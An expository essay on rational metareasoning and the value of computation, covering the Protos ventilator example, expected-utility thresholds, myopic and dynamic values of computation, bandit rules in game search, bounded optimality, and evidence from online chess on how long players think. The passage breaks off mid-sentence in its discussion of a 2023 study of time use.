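# When More Thinking Stops Paying: Rational Metareasoning and the Value of Computation

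## Choosing how long to think

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how a reasoner should choose what to think about and when to stop. Longer thought often leads to a better choice, but in the meantime opportunities close and situations get worse. A reasoner should therefore keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its eventual action exceeds the loss from delay. Researchers in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence developed the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly with slow reasoners in mind, namely people and the computers of the day. It applies just as well to extremely fast reasoners, though its predictions for them are less obvious.

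When a patient arrives in intensive care struggling to breathe, the physician can put her on a mechanical ventilator at once or work through the case first. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) built a program called Protos for such choices. Protos uses a network of medical probabilities and the patient's symptoms to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that she is in respiratory failure. The bounds move closer together as the program runs. In an urgent version of the case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended an action. In a less urgent version, it ran for 42 seconds. By then the upper bound had dropped below the probability at which ventilation becomes the better choice, so further computation could not have changed the recommendation.

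That threshold comes from expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and a belief, in this theory, is a probability. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the reasoner believes it to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four possible outcomes for the patient have these utilities:

| | She is in respiratory failure | She is not |
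|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 70 | 80 |
| Do not ventilate | 10 | 100 |

If the physician believes that failure is 40% likely, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 80 = 76, and not ventilating has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64, so she should ventilate. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of failure is 25%, which is the harm of needless ventilation (20 points) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of needed ventilation (60 points). In Horvitz's respiratory example, delay lowers only one utility in the table, that of ventilating a patient who really is failing. If it fell from 70 to 50 while the physician thought, ventilation would do less good and the threshold would rise to one third.

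The classical standard of rational choice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents this as the canonical picture of a perfectly rational person. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. A physician who ventilates a patient at a 40% probability of respiratory failure, then learns that the patient was never in failure, made a sound choice and had bad luck.

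### Observing and computing

Protos had the patient's symptoms from the start and received no new information during the 20 or 42 seconds. The symptoms and the network already determined the probability of respiratory failure, much as two large numbers determine their product, but the program still had to compute it. It assumed values for a few of the network's variables, which left an easier problem, and solved that problem for one set of assumed values after another. The remaining gap between the bounds came from the sets it had not yet reached. One intensive-care network that Horvitz used breaks up into 108 such subproblems.

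Each solved subproblem is a computation, or one step of thinking, such as an inference, a simulation, or the examination of one line of play in chess. Evidence is everything the reasoner has observed so far, and a computation works out what that evidence already implies. A blood test, by contrast, is an observation, because it adds a fact that neither the symptoms nor the network contained.

Ignorance that calls for observation is easy to confuse with ignorance that calls for computation, because the two feel much the same. Consider a tossed coin under a cup and the googolth digit of π (a googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros). A sensible person gives a probability of about one half to heads, and also about one half to the digit being odd. Thinking won't improve the guess about the coin, which requires lifting the cup. But the rules of arithmetic already determine the digit, so a long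 enough calculation would produce it without any observation. Bloom and Demski, who use the digit example in *Logical Uncertainty*, call this second kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. The distinction depends on who is asking. Someone who reads a digit of π off another person's printout has made an observation, even though the digit came from a computation.

Standard probability theory has no room for logical uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply. Considered alongside Russell and Subramanian's remark, this assumption makes the classical picture look rather lopsided. Unlike real reasoners, who always have unfinished thinking, a perfectly rational agent may be ignorant of any number of facts but has no thinking left to do, so it never has to decide when to stop.

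### From good enough to worth the cost

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that a theory of decision making should start from the limited time and limited powers of calculation that real decision makers have. He proposed that they satisfice (his blend of "satisfy" and "suffice"), meaning that they search until they find an option that meets some level of aspiration, and take it. Someone selling a house might settle on an acceptable price, accept the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if a month passes without one.

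Satisficing often describes what people do, but it is incomplete as advice because it gives no reason for choosing a particular threshold. A seller who counts the cost of searching compares the offer in hand with what she expects to gain by waiting, which depends on the chance of a better offer, how much better it would be, and the cost of another month on the market. She may take the same offer as the satisficer, but she can explain why the search should end there. Russell and Subramanian judged that Simon's programme had descriptive value and could even yield optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but produced no general account of how a limited reasoner ought to proceed. Simon came close to the seller's view in 1976, when he described the global problem as finding "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs".

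The tools for that calculation came from research on the value of observations. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a decision analyst who later supervised Horvitz's doctorate, worked out that a piece of information is worth the amount by which it would raise the expected utility of a choice. His example was a construction company bidding for a contract, and the sum it could reasonably pay to learn something on which its best bid depended. In the ventilator case, a test that revealed the patient's true condition would let the physician ventilate only when needed, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 88. Without the test her expected utility is 76, so the test is worth 12 points, before subtracting for its price and the effect of any delay. A test that could only move her belief between 30% and 50% would be worth nothing, because she would ventilate whatever it showed.

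Two years later James Matheson extended the idea from information to analysis itself. He considered how more modelling or calculation might change the quality of a decision, and what that change would be worth. To value a blood test, the physician needs beliefs about the patient's blood. Valuing a calculation is harder, because she needs beliefs about how it will come out, even though its result already follows from what she knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that she has already drawn every conclusion that follows from her knowledge, so it gives her no way to be unsure of the result.

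The statistician I. J. Good reached the same idea through chess, in a plan for a chess program that he published in 1968. A chess program examines positions that might arise, and each may or may not change which move looks best. Good proposed that the program choose what to examine based on how further examination would be likely to change its beliefs about the moves. He also distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I, the classical kind, maximises expected utility and ignores the time and effort of working out how. Type II, as he defined it in 1971, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (Horvitz traces the distinction back to a 1952 paper of Good's.) A Type II player with a minute left on the clock looks for the best move it can find in that minute, and it may stop sooner if the time would be better spent later in the game.

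For the most part these remained ideas about how a person or a program might reason in principle. In the 1980s researchers developed them into a theory for machines, largely because reasoning with probabilities could take computers too long. Inference in networks like the one inside Protos can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many researchers in artificial intelligence had already abandoned decision theory for rules of thumb for reasons like this. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz argued instead that decision theory should also be applied to the choice of how to reason. If delay is harmful enough, he argued, a rough approximation can have a higher expected utility than a complete analysis, so decision theory itself recommends the approximation. He defined the value of a stretch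 of reasoning as its benefit to the decision minus the harm from delay (or from the user's difficulty in following the reasoning), and proposed that a machine estimate this value as it runs.

At the end of the decade, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a method that let a game-playing program quickly estimate how a single computation, such as examining one more position, would affect its next move. The method did part of the work in advance so that estimating would not use up the time it was meant to save. Choosing among computations is itself a computation, so this problem never fully went away, and it led the field towards bounded optimality, the property of a program that does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

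### Years between events

In all of this work, time is short. The physician has seconds or minutes and the chess player has a clock, so the harm in thinking longer is mostly that the answer comes late. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a mind that would hardly have this problem. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do whatever a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

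The useful measure here is subjective time, which counts steps of thought instead of time on an outside clock. Using it requires no assumption about whether the mind feels anything. A mind sped up a millionfold has a million days, or about 2,700 years, of subjective time in one day outside.

| Time outside | Subjective time at 10,000× | Subjective time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
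| 10 minutes | 69 days | 19 years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Bostrom pictures such a mind, sped up ten thousand times, watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. A one-metre fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter, but he is right that events outside the mind would not speed up with its computing. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a ten-minute blood test as a nineteen-year wait. During that wait it works under fixed information, meaning that no new observation arrives while it thinks.

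Nineteen years would be far too short to finish thinking about some problems. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program that always calculated the right move in full might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A millionfold speed-up would still leave it 10<sup>44</sup> times too slow. In the ventilator case, by contrast, Protos had nothing left to gain by computing after 42 seconds, because the recommendation could no longer change. Yet the patient might still have been in respiratory failure. If 15% is the right probability given her symptoms, it will still be right after a thousand years of thought, and only a test could provide more information. So when a mind has years to think and no new evidence, at what point does further thought stop improving what it does?

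## What one more step of thinking is worth

Answering that question requires a way to put a number on a single computation. Howard's method for valuing an observation carries over almost unchanged. The reasoner works out how good its choice would be if it stopped now, and how good it expects the choice to be once it has the computation's result. The difference, less the cost, is the value of the computation:

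> value of computation = E[max<sub>a</sub> U′(a)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a) − cost

U(a) is the expected utility of action a given the reasoner's current beliefs, so the middle term is the utility it expects if it chooses now. U′(a) is the expected utility of the same action given the beliefs it will hold after the computation. The reasoner cannot know U′(a) in advance, because it depends on the computation's result. So it works out what it would choose after each possible result and averages the expected utilities of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result. E stands for that average. The cost is measured on the same scale as utility, and for the physician it is mostly the harm from delay.

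Suppose the physician, who puts respiratory failure at 40%, could run a calculation that would leave her at either 20% or 60%, with equal chances. (The two figures have to average 40%. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should already believe the higher figure.)

| Probability of failure after the calculation | Ventilate | Do not ventilate | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 82 | 82 |
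| 60% | 74 | 46 | 74 |
| Average | 76 | 64 | 78 |

The calculation raises her expected utility from 76 to 78. If the delay lowers her utility by half a point, the calculation has a net value of 1.5 points and she should run it.

The calculation helps because she can choose differently depending on the result. On average, it leaves her estimates for the two actions at 76 and 64, where they started. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, remark that this can make computing seem pointless.

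Russell and Wefald's method for game-playing programs, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), relies on a formula of this kind.

### Results that cannot change the choice

A computation that cannot change the choice is worth nothing, however much information it provides. The same is true of a medical test if the physician would ventilate the patient whatever the result. The first two terms of the formula are then equal and cancel out, leaving only the cost.

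Game programs can save a great deal of work this way, since many positions have no bearing on the next move. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (posted in 2013 but dating from around 1990) describes an Othello program that skips a position if no change in its estimated value could alter which move looks best. The program keeps running the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, then plays the move that looks best. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only lines it can prove irrelevant. When the opponent looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in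 positions examined.

The amount of information a computation yields is a poor guide to its value, even when the result could change the choice. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that a reasoner who always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available. The proof uses two unrelated yes-or-no questions whose answers the reasoner has to guess, illustrated here with invented numbers. For the first, both answers are equally likely and a wrong guess costs a penny. For the second, one answer is 90% likely and a wrong guess costs a pound. Working out the first answer yields one bit of information and saves half a penny on average, while working out the second yields less than half a bit but saves ten pence on average. Information and value coincide in one special case, where the task is to state probabilities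 and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

Tuisov also shows that the value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. A reasoner can always ignore a result and do what it would have done anyway, so a result that it weighs correctly cannot lower its expected utility.

### A safe option and an uncertain one

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) analysed a choice simple enough to work out by hand. One option is worth a known amount, here 0.5. The other is worth either 1 or 0, and the reasoner does not know how often it is worth 1. At the start, every frequency between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option any number of times before choosing, and each simulation gives 1 or 0 at the unknown frequency. In a game, the uncertain option might be a risky move, and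 each simulation might play out the rest of the game at random and record a win or a loss.

After s successes in n simulations, the expected payment from the uncertain option is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulations this is 1/2, the same as the safe option. The first simulation is equally likely to raise the estimate to 2/3, in which case the reasoner would take the uncertain option, or lower it to 1/3, in which case the reasoner would take the safe 1/2. The expected payment with one simulation is therefore the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12. That is 1/12 more than the 1/2 expected without it, so the first simulation is worth 1/12 before subtracting its cost.

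Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the reasoner would keep the uncertain option. A failure would lower it to 1/2 and make the two options equal again. The reasoner has no reason to switch in either case, so the second simulation is worth 0.

Two more simulations have some value because both might fail, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The estimate would then be 2/5, and switching to the safe option would gain 1/10. The expected gain from the two simulations is therefore 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 0.017, before accounting for the computation they use.

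| Results so far | Expected payment from the uncertain option | Value of one more simulation, before cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| One success | 2/3 | 0 |
| One failure | 1/3 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/20 |

The myopic rule continues only if the next computation alone is expected to improve the decision enough to justify the time it takes. In this problem it always stops after one simulation, however little time simulations take, because a second simulation alone would add 0 expected value whatever the first one's result. Its expected value never exceeds 0.583, while that of a reasoner that kept simulating would approach 0.625.

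Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the reasoner's utility. After the first success, it is worth running one more simulation, and then a second only if that one fails. If that one succeeds, the reasoner can stop, because one more failure could not make it switch. The second simulation is needed only a third of the time, so this plan subtracts 0.0133 on average, less than its expected gain of 0.017. Committing to both simulations in advance would be a mistake, because it would subtract 0.02 for the same gain.

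The myopic rule tends to stop too early because, as Hay and colleagues explain, changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) describe an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation of the storm may not make her confident enough to leave a city alone, but two might. They also measured how much the rule can lose, using a task in which a program gathers evidence for up to 29 steps and then predicts which of two things will happen. Across the per-step penalties at which taking more than one step is worthwhile, a policy they trained to look further ahead scored 20% higher on average than the myopic rule. Russell and Wefald had already called the assumption behind the rule untenable in general, though a program that relied on it soundly beat alpha-beta search at Othello.

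The rule works perfectly when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information doesn't always have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that each action is best over a whole range of beliefs, so a small change in belief won't change what a reasoner well inside one range does. Whitmeyer proves, however, that returns do diminish if the reasoner can always get the most useful information of a given quantity. The reasoner can then choose a small chance of decisive news, which is worth something, over faint news that is certain to arrive. Simulations don't offer that choice. After the first success, the next simulation will shift the estimate modestly whether it succeeds or fails, and neither shift is large enough to change the decision.

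Frazier and Powell (2010) found in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that when many options look identical and measurements are limited, ignoring some options completely is often better than spreading the measurements evenly.

### Thinking as a sequence of choices

To avoid the myopic rule's mistake, a reasoner has to value a computation together with those that might follow it. Hay and colleagues do this with a Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision maker that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In this model, how the process reached a state does not affect what happens next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

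In ordinary uses of the model, the states describe the world and the actions change it. Here, a state is the list of results the reasoner has so far, and the available actions are the remaining computations and stopping. Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and adds one result to the list. Stopping ends the process and has a reward equal to the expected utility of the option that now looks best.

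In the two-option example, counts of successes and failures are enough to describe the state. The value of a state, V, is the expected total reward from there on under the optimal policy:

> V(state) = the larger of max<sub>a</sub> U(a) and −c + E[V(next state)]

If the reasoner can choose among several computations, the second quantity is calculated for the best one. Tuisov calls the second quantity minus the first the dynamic value of the computation. Unlike the myopic value, it includes the benefit of being able to continue. After one success in the example, a further simulation that costs 0.01 has a myopic value of −0.01 but a dynamic value of at least 0.003, because of the plan described above. The reasoner should stop when no computation has a positive dynamic value.

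The chance to think later can also affect which action is best now. Sezener and Dayan imagine a person choosing between two rooms, one with two closed boxes and the other with five. She may enter only one room and take the money from only one box. Each box is equally likely to hold any amount from £0 to £100. If she must choose a box blind, she expects £50 in either room. If she can look inside all the boxes in the room she enters, she expects about £67 in the first room and £83 in the second. A planner that ignored the chance to look after entering would value the rooms equally.

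### How long the best policy thinks

The value of perfect information is how much better the reasoner would expect to do if it learned all the relevant unknown facts before acting. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the cost of each computation:

> E[N] ≤ value of perfect information / c

The optimal policy must do at least as well as stopping immediately, which is always possible. Its expected gain from better choices must therefore be at least c × E[N], the expected total penalty for computing. That gain cannot exceed the value of perfect information, because no set of results can support better choices than knowing the facts. So c × E[N] is at most the value of perfect information.

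In the two-option example, a reasoner who knew what the uncertain option was about to pay would get 1 half of the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.75. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.25, so if each simulation costs 0.01, the optimal policy runs at most 25 simulations on average. The true average is lower, partly because simulations can reveal only how often the uncertain option pays, not what it will pay next.

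A second theorem is that the optimal policy continues wherever the myopic rule does. If doing one computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best plan that begins with a computation must also be better than stopping now. Continuing is therefore correct whenever the myopic rule recommends it, but the rule can stop too early.

A rule that looks only one step ahead is right to stop if it would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The net gain from a series of computations is the sum of the net gains from its steps, so if no step can yield a net gain, no series can. Hay and colleagues use this to find a limit for the two-option problem. One more simulation is worth most when the options are level, and after n simulations it is then worth 0.25/(n + 3), because each new result changes the estimate less as results accumulate. If each simulation subtracts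 0.01 from utility, none can yield a net gain once n reaches 22, so the optimal policy never runs more than 22.

Some problems have no such limit. In another of their examples, the safe option again yields 0.5, but the uncertain option yields 1 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the reasoner's beliefs depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005, the optimal policy continues until the two counts differ by two. From a tie, the chance of being tied again two simulations later is 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but one success and one failure, in either order, have a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) The policy runs 3.6 simulations on average, far below the theorem's ceiling of 50, but about one run in 3,300 is still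 tied after 20 simulations, and no fixed number of simulations is enough to guarantee that a run will end.

A reasoner can therefore follow the best possible policy and still spend more on a decision than perfect information would have been worth. If the counts are tied after 60 simulations, the reasoner's beliefs are exactly those it began with, so the next simulation is as worthwhile as the first was. The money already spent can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect the choice. Hay and colleagues say that such a policy can compute forever, though by their own theorem the probability of this is zero.

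### Simulations and slot machines

Choosing what to simulate looks much like a problem in statistics called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Each pull gives the gambler information about one machine, but it also wins or loses money. A good bandit rule therefore has to balance trying uncertain machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

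In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied a bandit rule to simulated games. Their method, UCT, favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations and adds a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. It became the core of MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT solves the wrong problem. A simulated loss does the program no more harm than a simulated win, and only the move it finally plays matters. A bandit rule avoids moves that look poor, even though simulating one of them again may be the best way to find out whether to choose it. Bandit rules also don't determine when to stop simulating, because they assume that the gambler keeps playing.

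Hay and colleagues compared the bandit rule behind UCT with rules based on the value of information, using problems with 25 uncertain options and between 200 and 2,000 simulations. The bandit rule always did considerably worse. They then modified a strong Go program to use a value-of-information rule for the first move of each simulation, and to save simulations for later turns if more on the current turn would add little. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The bandit rule can still be a useful starting point. In Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a program for the board game Hex began with UCT, learned by trial and error which simulations to run, and outperformed UCT when simulations were few.

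Computations are harder to tell apart from real actions when an AI agent operates a computer through its windows and buttons. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefit and cost to these agents, but it does not count every tool use as a computation, since a tool may both return information and press a button.

In a bandit problem, under standard conditions, the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score that depends only on that machine's own record and always pulling the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show with a small example that no such scores exist for computations. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B either 0.25 or 1.75, with the two values equally likely in each case. The reasoner can examine either option to learn its exact value, which subtracts 0.2 from the final total. With only these two options,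 it should examine A first. B has the higher average, 1 against 0, and the reasoner would choose it even if it turned out to be worth 0.25, but would switch to A on learning that A is worth 1.5. If a third option is certain to be worth 1, the reasoner should examine B first, because it can take the third option if B is worth only 0.25. Adding the third option changes which of A and B to examine first, even though their own values are the same, so the optimal policy has to consider all the options together. Tuisov notes that finding this policy is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

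## Bounded optimality and the cost of deciding when to stop

The formula for the value of a computation subtracts the cost of the computation but leaves out the cost of using the formula. A physician who wonders whether to run one more calculation has to estimate what it would be worth while the patient waits. Perhaps she should first ask whether the estimate is worth making, but that question also takes time, and so does deciding whether to ask it. If she must always judge whether thinking is worthwhile before doing any, she can never begin.

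Metareasoning can be useful despite this regress. Russell's Othello program used some of its computation to choose which positions to examine, and it examined far fewer as a result. But no reasoner can apply the rule "compute only if it is worth the time" to every computation, because applying the rule is itself a computation. At some level the reasoner has to follow a procedure without first checking that it is worth the time, so it needs some other reason to trust that procedure.

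### A fixed price for the top level

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divided a reasoner's time into three parts: solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and working out how much time to give to each. They could treat the last part as a small constant because they had solved the equations beforehand, so the running program only had to put a few numbers into a formula.

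Their simplest model leaves out planning and asks only how long to work. The quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Each second of delay costs c. One more second of work adds about k × e<sup>−kt</sup> to the quality, and the reasoner should stop when that gain has fallen to c:

> best stopping time = ln(k/c) / k

If k is 0.1 and c, the loss per second of delay, is 0.04, the reasoner should work for 9.2 seconds, for a net gain of 0.23. If c doubles, it should stop after 2.2 seconds, and the net gain falls to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should not start. Horvitz and Breese allow a hundredth of a second for applying the formula, which is small enough to ignore.

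Planning is useful when it speeds up solving, for instance by finding an easier way to state the problem. If the only aim is to have a complete answer as early as possible, the reasoner should plan until another second of planning would save only one second of solving.

The formula takes little computation because somebody has already learned k, the rate at which work makes progress on this kind of problem. Suppose a problem is harder than usual and its true k is 0.05. A reasoner that uses the usual value will still work for 9.2 seconds and gain almost nothing, while stopping after 4.5 seconds would have gained 0.02. Finding out that a problem is unusual also takes time, so a previously learned k ends the regress only for problems that resemble earlier ones.

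### When choosing what to think about is the harder problem

The calculation gets much harder when the reasoner has several things to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save by computing for any given time on each city. In five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city, which it would have ignored with only five.

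One extra hour changes the plan completely because the third city's savings come late. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With only three cities and whole hours, the company could try all 21 ways of dividing five hours. The problem also becomes easy if each hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before, since the company can then give each successive hour to the city where it saves most. But many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that improves nothing, so this condition often fails in practice.

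In another of their examples, a robot may dig at one of three sites or not dig at all.

| Option | Value if the metal is there | Chance that it is there | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig for gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Dig for silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Dig for copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Do not dig | 1 in any case | | |

The tests for silver and copper are perfect, and the test for gold is nearly perfect. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be present than gold.

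After the tests, the robot only has to compare four numbers. Choosing which test to run first is NP-hard in general, even when each option takes a single step to evaluate and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. The same proof applies if the steps are computations instead of physical tests. This supports Russell and Subramanian's remark that choosing computations is often harder than the problem those computations are meant to solve.

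These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and a good approximation may do almost as well. Callaway and colleagues used learning to find one, the policy that beat the myopic rule by 20%. The true value of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, so they estimated it as a weighted mix of such quantities and chose the weights by testing many settings in practice runs. Nearly all the work of deciding how to think is done during this training, and when a real decision arrives, the program only computes a few simple quantities and adds them up.

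### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian built a general theory around this idea. They compared four standards that a designer might set for an agent:

| Standard | What the agent does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every moment, takes the best action given its evidence | Computing takes time, so no real machine can do this outside trivial environments |
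| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the action that was best when it began to think | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carries out the best series of computations and then acts | Choosing the series also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Runs a program that does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment | Somebody has to find the program |

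Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II rationality as metalevel rationality. It is directly subject to the regress because it requires the agent to find the best sequence of computations but allows no time for finding it. Bounded optimality accounts for the time spent on all computation, including choosing what to compute, because it judges a program only by how well the agent ultimately performs.

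A chess computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the highest average score under tournament rules. If a program spends ten seconds per move deciding what to compute, those seconds come off its clock, and its results reflect the lost time. A designer who compares results therefore doesn't need to judge whether each step was worth its time, or whether it was worth the time to check. The best program might do a great deal of metareasoning or none.

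Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for some simple machines, including one that sorts mail. The machine must put each letter into a bin before the next one arrives, and it can read the address with several procedures, the slower ones being more accurate. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline always falls at ten seconds, the best program runs only the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within the ten seconds, that program scores 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time only three times in ten, while the 5-second procedure scores 0.25. The designer makes this calculation once, in advance, so the machine doesn't have to compare procedures as it sorts.

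With random deadlines, running several procedures in sequence can work better than running just one, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the next letter comes early. In a simulation with about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

Finding the best program is rarely possible, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if some fixed speed-up, the same for all rivals and environments, would make it at least as good as any rival running at the original speed in every sufficiently complex environment. A program that needs a machine three times faster to match the best is, in their phrase, "basically along the right lines", but one that falls further and further behind as problems grow does not meet the standard.

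This slack allows for a program that handles an unknown deadline. It runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, always keeping the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline falls after five seconds. On a machine four times faster, the program does twenty seconds' worth of work in that time, which is enough to finish the first four procedures (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15). The last was designed for eight seconds, so its answer is at least as good as that of a program designed for exactly five seconds and run on the original machine. The same arithmetic works for any deadline, so a fourfold speed-up makes up for not knowing the deadline in advance.

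No such trick can determine when the program should stop if there is no deadline and an answer loses value with each second of delay. Russell and Subramanian show that the program then needs outside information about how the value of an answer changes with time. They calculate a target quality in advance from this loss of value, and the program stops when an answer reaches it. The target is Simon's aspiration level, with a justification for where it is set.

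### An agent in the middle of a decision

All this is advice for designers. A physician at a bedside is already running the program her training gave her. She would like to do what the best program for her brain would do, but working that out would take more computation while the patient waits.

Bounded optimality offers no practical guidance for a single decision. The best program for one particular chess position plays the best move instantly, without any search, but nobody can identify that program without first finding the move. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge in a footnote that bounded optimality coincides with metalevel rationality when an agent is designed for a single decision in a single situation. Their standard helps only when an agent faces more situations than it could store answers for, and so needs a general way of thinking.

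A designer's search for a good program also takes effort, so the regress has not quite disappeared. It does less harm here because the designer searches once for a program that will make many decisions. The search can also stop before it finds the best program, with a known limit on how much worse the result will be. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who learns the program's procedures from experience. If each procedure is within some margin of the best available, and the estimates of their quality are accurate to within a second margin, the finished program will very probably fall short of the best by no more than the first margin plus twice the second.

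The physician can be her own designer between patients. If her records show that a second hour of analysis has almost never changed her treatment of a certain condition, she can adopt a rule of stopping after one. With the next such patient, she follows the rule without re-examining it because she trusts its record in similar cases. Such a rule seems to be the most the theory can offer an agent in the middle of a decision. The theory offers least when the decision is unlike any the agent has faced, which may well be the position of a mind with years to think about a single event.

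### Whether people stop in the right place

In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman pointed out that theories of this kind make the odd assumption that people who cannot find the best action can still find the best way of deciding. Online chess is a good place to study whether people come close to deciding in the best way, because chess websites record how long each player spends on each move, and chess programs far stronger than any human can grade the moves.

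Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position, they used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to search for the best move at depths 1 and 15. The depth-1 search, which looks only at the board straight after each possible move, stood in for a player's first impression, and the depth-15 search stood in for careful thought. They used the deeper search to estimate the chance of winning after the best move found by each search, and took the difference as the benefit of thinking. When both searches gave the same move, the benefit was zero.

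Under all eleven time limits in the study, players spent longer on positions where thinking could help more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

This measure relies on hindsight, since a player cannot know beforehand whether careful thought will confirm the first impression. Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit, treating the shallow evaluation of each move as uncertain and averaging over what a deeper search might find. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the hindsight measure did. As the theory requires, players thought longer when their first choice might easily have been wrong, even if it turned out to be right.

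Better players showed a stronger link between the benefit of thinking and the time they spent on it under every time limit, but Russek and colleagues call the effect of skill modest. Within a single game, the rank correlation between benefit and time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time must come from something else.

Players might put their time in the right places and still use too much of it. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) tests whether they do. A player who divides time well stops thinking about a move when one more second would improve it by exactly as much as losing that second would harm later moves. Howard measured the harm by estimating how far a player's chance of winning falls with one second less on the clock. The estimate of the improvement came from comparing moves by the same player, at the same turn and in about equally good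 positions, in games with different time limits.

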